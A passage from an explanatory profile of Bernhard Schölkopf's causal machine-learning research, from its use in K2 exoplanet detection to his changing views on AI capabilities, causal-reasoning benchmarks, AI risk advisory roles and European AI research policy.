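| 5 | −100 | −200 | −220 | +20 |
| 6 | −100 | −260 | −220 | −40 |

Exposure 3 looks bright in the raw measurements. After the subtraction, exposures 3 and 6 both lie 60 below the rest, which is the true depth of the transit. The constant shift of 20 doesn't matter because the search is for dips.

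Real comparison stars do not reveal the telescope's errors perfectly. Schölkopf and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the estimate is E[Var(f(N) | X)], the part of the telescope's effect that remains uncertain once X is known. Under further conditions, this error shrinks to zero as the number of comparison stars grows, because their individual variations average out. *Half-sibling regression meets exoplanet imaging* (2022) adapts the method to direct images of planets, where stray starlight is part of the noise.

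Kepler lost a second means of steering in 2013, and its continued mission, K2, had much larger pointing errors. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen call this "a godsend" for a method designed to remove such errors. *A systematic search for transiting planets in the K2 data* (Foreman-Mackey, Montet and colleagues, 2015), which Schölkopf co-authored, reported 36 candidate planets around 31 stars. For one star without a known planet, modelling the shared errors reduced the noise from 264 to 31 parts per million.

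However, the team found these candidates by summarising the errors shared by all the stars in 150 curves and fitting these together with a box-shaped dip. They did not subtract the errors first and search afterwards, which they call "dangerous" because a flexible model of the errors can absorb part of a transit and make it look shallower. When they added an artificial transit to real data, subtracting 10 curves left too much noise and subtracting 150 weakened the transit, while the joint fit recovered the right depth. The discovery therefore supports the idea of using other stars to expose the telescope's errors, but the team needed more than the formula for Q̂ to make it.

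Montet, Morton and colleagues then checked the list in *Stellar and Planetary Properties of K2 Campaign 1 Candidates* (2015). They validated 21 candidates as planets at the 99 per cent confidence level, 17 of them for the first time, and identified six as likely false positives.

This is a scientific success for causal thinking, but people chose the variables and worked out that the telescope was the confounder. The 2015 method paper states that the method does not infer causal structures. The success therefore gives little evidence that a machine can find the variables for itself.

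### Was there water on K2-18b?

Schölkopf told the Leopoldina in 2023 that the first exoplanet his team found happened to lie in the habitable zone, and that its atmosphere turned out to contain water vapour. He meant K2-18b, which was listed with 35 other candidates. The congress lecture describes it more carefully as a planet the team was the first to detect. It circles its star every 33 days, and Montet and colleagues estimated its temperature at 272 kelvin, about −1 °C, give or take 15 degrees.

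The detection of water is more doubtful. In 2019 two teams reported it from Hubble Space Telescope data, and Schölkopf described the finding in an essay that year. From 2021 on, models of the atmosphere suggested that methane had produced most of the signal. The James Webb Space Telescope, which covers a wider range of wavelengths and could tell the two gases apart, detected methane but no water vapour, as *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025) recounts. Hu, Bello-Arufe and colleagues (2025), in *A water-rich interior in the temperate sub-Neptune K2-18 b*, added four more transits and again detected no water vapour.

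So Schölkopf was repeating a 2019 result that astronomers had already called into question. There may still be water lower down, as Hu and colleagues infer either a thick envelope with at least 10 per cent water or an ocean beneath a thin atmosphere, with the vapour condensing before it reaches the layers that Webb can observe. But *The Atmospheric Composition of Sub-Neptune K2-18 b and Implications for its Formation* (2025) cites a reanalysis that favours a small Neptune-like planet with no ocean. None of this affects the detection of the planet itself.

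### The search for compelling applications

Nine years after the planet search, Schölkopf told the podcast that causality researchers still had to convince everyone else in machine learning, and that "we need compelling applications" to do it. He also urged them to "get our hands dirty" and learn to train powerful generative models, which produce images, text or other data. He thinks many people who work on controlling what these models produce are working on causality without knowing it. For example, dimming the lamp in a generated picture without changing the cup is an intervention on one variable. His group has already tried something similar by finding separable parts inside a trained image generator and exchanging them between pictures to make hybrids.

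Another goal in the congress lecture is to build causal "digital twins", models of complex systems in which one could try out interventions. The working system it describes in this context is statistical. It estimates the properties of merging black holes from gravitational waves within seconds, fast enough for astronomers to point other telescopes at the event. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen expect that building such models from causal mechanisms will improve them, but they present this as a plan.

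A proof that ideal data would determine a causal representation does not show that machines can learn one at the scale of today's large models, and a network trained on real video may still fail to find it. Locatello, who led Amazon's research on the subject, told Amazon Science about one obstacle in 2022. His team had built a network that chose and combined learned functions afresh for each input, as a causal model might, but this was "not very scalable". A simpler version that fixed the route through the network in advance improved performance under distribution shift. The team also compared existing methods on a wide range of shifted data. None of them was explicitly causal, and Locatello said that causal ones "should eventually" do better.

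Two years later, his group's paper *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) still described a scattered field, with many methods, each developed for "carefully crafted problem settings". It proposed to unite them through the search for what stays the same across datasets. That would make the theory tidier, but a user would still need data that fit one of the settings.

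Moran and Aragam make a different case for the field in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025). They accept that ordinary deep networks perform best in many areas, and credit this partly to the representations the networks learn, but object that those representations are hard to interpret. A causal model that was easier to interpret could be worth having even if it predicted no better than an ordinary one. This is a smaller promise than Schölkopf made in 2021, when he tied causal representations to reasoning.

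Ordinary networks have learned some causal structure without any special design. In 2025, Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a small transformer only to predict the next symbol, and it then answered counterfactual questions about invented systems. But its training text included a name for every variable, so the network never had to work out what the variables were.

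## Where does he say AI is heading, and how have his claims held up?

In his main interviews, Schölkopf gives no date for human-level AI and no probability of disaster. He describes the limits of AI systems at the time and warns against reading too much into their abilities. Such remarks become outdated quickly, so it matters when he made them.

### From "hype" to a concession

In October 2019, Times Higher Education asked Schölkopf to separate hype from reality. He said AI had made major progress on hard problems such as recognising objects and translating text, but only where the training data represented the task well and the future looked like the past (in technical terms, the i.i.d. assumption). He said machines were poor at applying knowledge from one problem to a related one, which people do very well. He therefore thought it naive to extrapolate from the successes, and called everything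 related to superintelligence hype "at this point".

In spring 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, Silke Hahn's article *Top researchers on the AI Act* reported that Schölkopf found the public discussion too heated. He thought the media had given too much weight to terms such as "god-like AI" and AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities), which did not help people understand what was at stake. He pointed out that most large models were still transformers, a design already five years old. For him, the essential question was how large and diverse the training set was.

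Late that year he told the Leopoldina that it was "absolutely fascinating" how well language models worked. He described them as a distillation of humanity's written culture. But because using them feels like chatting with a person, people are tempted to credit them with properties they do not have. He saw a danger in thinking that we have solved the problem of intelligence and understand how it works.

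On the Causal Bandits Podcast in 2024, Schölkopf conceded that AI researchers had sometimes been too quick to dismiss "stupid correlational learning", and that current systems compellingly demonstrated how far it goes. He suggested that a lot of human thinking may work that way too, since someone facing a predator has no time for careful causal reasoning. He still maintained that, "if we're honest", most of the impressive things AI can do are large-scale pattern recognition.

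Between 2019 and 2024, Schölkopf's complaint shifted from what machines fail to do, which anyone can test, to mostly how they work. Test scores can't settle the later complaint, because a person determined to call a system a pattern recogniser could keep doing so whatever it achieved.

His known printed statements from 2025 and 2026 are about research institutions and don't revise these views, so his last detailed remarks on language models in print are more than two years old. In a video portrait from March 2025, he discusses AI's opportunities and risks, including its influence on politics and public opinion, and calls for a responsible approach and strong European research, according to Hector Fellow Academy's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

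One of the 2023 remarks is already incomplete. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in mathematics, coding and autonomous work come from both large-scale training on data and a later stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that stage, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The size and diversity of the training set still matter, but the model now also learns from its own attempts.

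### Can machines now carry knowledge over?

His 2019 claim about transfer is the easiest to test. The closest test is *ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation published in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player must try actions, watch what changes, work out the goal and reach it without wasting many moves. At launch, people could solve all the games, while the best AI models scored under 1 per cent.

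By November that had changed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent on the standard setup. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, published the same month, he quoted ARC Prize figures that put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3 per cent on the same setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

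The games are related but different, which is the situation Schölkopf described in 2019. Players learn the rules by intervening, which he has long wanted machines to do. "Not very good" at transfer no longer describes the best models of December 2026.

It is less clear how far the result generalizes. Developers had eight months to train models on games of this type, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the format. The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two setups means that success also depended on what engineers built around the model. The games also have discrete moves and rules that stay fixed while the player explores, unlike a kitchen that a robot enters for the first time.

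*Humanity's First Exam*, published by Kelly and colleagues at Google in November 2026, measures how reliably models answer 544 questions that are simple for people. The researchers built these from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when each had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

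That fall could reflect random mistakes as well as a failure to transfer a solution to a closely related problem. A model that gives a wrong answer at random 3 per cent of the time will get five answers in a row right only about 86 per cent of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86), even if the variation itself causes no errors. Real mistakes are less evenly spread, so some of the fall may well come from the variants, but we can't tell how much from the two headline figures. The types of error are more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. This fits Schölkopf's view that finding the right variables in raw pixels is a hard problem in itself.

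Mathematical proofs are a different kind of test. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself, and the paper gives a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

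A model that solves a problem nobody had solved before cannot have memorised the solution. It has to apply known techniques in a new setting, which is a demanding form of transfer. This is strong evidence against describing what it does as "pattern recognition", if that means matching a question to an answer already seen. But mathematics is an easier setting for a learner than driving in changing weather, because the rules stay the same between training and use, a checker can reject bad attempts, and one success after many failures is enough.

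Schölkopf called superintelligence hype because machines did not transfer what they knew. He was judging the AI of 2019, and no system of that year came anywhere near superintelligence. No public system of December 2026 far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks either, since the strongest ones still make mistakes on questions that are easy for people. But his argument about transfer has lost much of its force, and anyone making the same judgement today would need a better reason.

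### Three cats or millions

The Leopoldina's interviewer said that a child learns what a cat is from three examples while a neural network needs millions. Schölkopf replied that the child may manage with three because it already knows dogs, and knows how a dog's appearance changes with the angle and the light. Networks "start from scratch for every problem", he said, and researchers had not really worked out how to make computers reuse earlier learning in this way.

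This claim was already too strong for language models in 2023. In 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI had shown in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that a model trained on a large amount of text could take up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. Such a model draws on what it learned before, as Schölkopf says the child does.

Of Schölkopf's claims about the weaknesses of AI, the one about how much earlier learning it needs has held up best. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) puts a child's language input at less than 100 million words and says that large models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as much. The comparison exaggerates the child's advantage a little, because children also learn by seeing, touching and getting answers, and it ignores whatever evolution has built in. Even so, the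 benchmark results of 2026 don't bear on his claim, because scores don't measure how much data a model was trained on.

### Recalling causes and working them out

Schölkopf has also helped test language models on causality directly. Such tests are easy to misread, because a model can state that smoking causes cancer without being able to infer causes.

The Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a dataset from Schölkopf's own circle, contain measurements of paired variables, such as altitude and temperature, whose causal direction is known. Researchers made the dataset to test methods that infer the direction from the measurements. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) instead gave models only the names of the variables. The best result was 97 per cent, 13 points above earlier methods. The team also found that the models had memorised part of the dataset.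 The models' knowledge is very useful to a scientist who needs a first guess at a causal graph, but the result is little evidence of how they would do with variables that nobody has written about.

Jin, Chen and colleagues, including Schölkopf, designed *CLadder* (2023) to get around this. Its questions, about 10,000 in all, have yes-or-no answers and cover all three rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation. Each question describes a small causal model in words and supplies the probabilities, and a program computes the right answer. Some stories fit common sense, some contradict it, and some use made-up words, so that remembering facts about the world does not help and may hurt.

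Guessing gets about half of the questions right. GPT-4, the strongest model then available, got 62 per cent. When the researchers told it to follow a series of steps (draw the graph, identify the type of question, write the formula, put in the numbers), it got 70 per cent. On the stories that contradict common sense, the same prompt raised its score from 60 to 70 per cent. So GPT-4 could do part of the calculation, but it often failed to organise the work on its own.

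*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which Schölkopf also co-wrote, removed the stories. Its test, Corr2Cause, gives a model the correlations among a few lettered variables, and the model must judge whether a causal statement necessarily follows. Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with one another. If no other variables are involved and no effects cancel out, A and B must both cause C, because any other arrangement of the links would make A and B correlate. "A causes C" therefore follows. Suppose instead that A and B correlate but become independent once C is held fixed. Then A may affect B through C, B may affect A through C, or C may cause both, so "A causes C" might be true but doesn't necessarily follow.

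The researchers tested 17 models, and most scored close to random guessing. They used the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false "valid" verdicts and has a maximum of 100. Random guessing scored 20, GPT-4 29 and the best model 33. Extra training on the task raised some models to very high scores, but these fell when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. The models had learned surface features of the problems rather than the method for solving them, a small example of what Schölkopf complained about in 2019.

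These results are now out of date. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) used Corr2Cause to test reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models did much better than conventional ones, and prompts that split the task into stages brought nearly threefold improvements over conventional baselines. Even those reasoning models are old by the standards of December 2026, so the 2023 scores are not good evidence of what AI cannot do.

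Schölkopf's two tests also don't measure what he considers hardest, which is forming a causal description by observing the world. Both tests supply the variables and the relevant facts, so a perfect score would prove only that a model can reason from a causal description it has been given. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing the harder skill, because players have to discover which things on the screen matter.

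### Advising on risk

Although Schölkopf has called superintelligence hype, he was a Senior Adviser to the International AI Safety Report in 2025 and 2026. More than 100 experts wrote the second edition under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, at the request of the British government. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen, the report sets out evidence on the capabilities and dangers of general-purpose AI but does not recommend policies.

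In February 2026 he also joined a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. Its 40 members were chosen from over 2,600 applicants, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Scientific Director Bernhard Schölkopf Joins UN Global AI Panel*. The panel is to report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and to write briefs on urgent topics. We can't tell from either appointment how dangerous he thinks AI is.

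The open letters he has signed are about regulation. In April 2023, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, he supported *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* by LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets for AI. The signatories welcomed regulation but asked Parliament to ensure that open-source developers could reasonably comply, to match the rules to the actual risk, and to build public supercomputers for research. They argued that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can inspect a model, find its faults and prepare countermeasures. Schölkopf made the same case to Hahn, saying that public research helps to control and prevent harmful uses.

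The letter's main weakness is that it doesn't address the opposite danger, which is that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the model. But the signatories did want the highest-risk systems tested on public machines, in a closed environment with strong security.

They also objected that the category "general purpose AI" was vague and lacked broad scientific support. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 still regulates general-purpose models by that name, although it exempts many open-source ones from some of the paperwork. The safety report that Schölkopf advises is also about general-purpose AI. A second letter from LAION, backed by the ELLIS board, of which he was a member, asked lawmakers to regulate how people use AI and not the algorithms themselves.

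Two better-known appeals deal with extreme risks. He is not among the first fifty or so names under the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which in 2023 called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He is also not among the initial signatories in the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*. Both appeals have many other supporters, and there are many reasons someone might not sign, so his absence from these lists is no evidence of what he thinks about either appeal.

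### "Don't chase after the Americans"

When the Leopoldina asked whether Europe stood any chance against companies that spend billions on training, Schölkopf listed three options for researchers. They could train a model from scratch, but no university, or even a Max Planck Institute, has the computing power for that. They could fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for particular problems. Or they could use the interface that OpenAI or Google provides. He then said Europeans "should not just chase after the Americans" but make sure innovation happens in Europe as well.

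The slogan makes sense in light of the list, because the first option was not available to his colleagues and the other two depend on somebody else having built the model. LAION warned in its letter of a point of no return at which Europe would only consume AI made elsewhere.

Public supercomputers would reopen the first option. Schölkopf told Hahn that any site would need a "critical mass" of machines, and he doubted that EU countries would quickly agree on a site. He wanted several clusters the size of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, so that a single project could not block the only suitable machine for months. He also complained that groups waste energy by training on similar data because they can't access one another's finished models. Christoph Schuhmann, a co-founder of LAION, estimated that a machine with 25,000 graphics processors, about what people thought GPT-4 had required,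 would cost around two billion euros. He wanted Europe to aim for four times as many processors.

Schölkopf has put more of his own effort into people and institutions. He told the Leopoldina that the best graduates used to want a career in science, but that many now want to join a top industrial laboratory. Cyber Valley, the research cluster he co-founded around Tübingen, is based on the idea that a region needs universities, companies and start-ups close together to keep these graduates. ELLIS is meant to do something similar across borders, for example by giving doctoral students supervisors in two countries. When its Tübingen institute opened in 2023, he said that its research should be "anchored in European values" (Tübingen AI Center, *Europe's first ELLIS Institute is launched in Tübingen*).

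In 2019 he told Times Higher Education that many of the most surprising developments ultimately come from academia, perhaps because tenure gives people freedom and time. Seven years later, that claim is harder to defend for AI itself. American companies produced both the models with the high November scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem.

Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory that opened in Paris in 2023 to do open AI research, is an attempt to combine the two worlds. Schölkopf joined its scientific committee at the start, according to Cyber Valley's *Launch of Europe’s independent AI research lab*. In May 2026 Kyutai and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen founded a joint laboratory, KE:SAI, with offices in both cities. It works on physical AI, meaning systems such as robots and cars that act in the real world. Andreas Geiger of the University of Tübingen runs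 it, Kashyap Chitta is chief technology officer, and Schölkopf belongs to the founding team. Kyutai provides the first funding. Kyutai's original backers were two French companies, iliad and CMA CGM, and the philanthropy of the Americans Eric and Wendy Schmidt, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Kyutai and ELLIS Tübingen launch KE:SAI* (2026).

The plan follows from what Schölkopf has been saying for years. The team wants compact representations of the world in which robots can learn by simulation, with less data and computing power. It has also chosen a field where, by its own account, open sharing has not yet brought the rapid progress seen elsewhere in AI, and where Europe has large car makers and manufacturers to work with. The first milestone is a complete, openly available self-driving system that performs as well as the best. If a small laboratory can build one, and it works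 because of the compact representations rather than simply more driving data, Schölkopf will have the compelling application he was still asking for in 2024.
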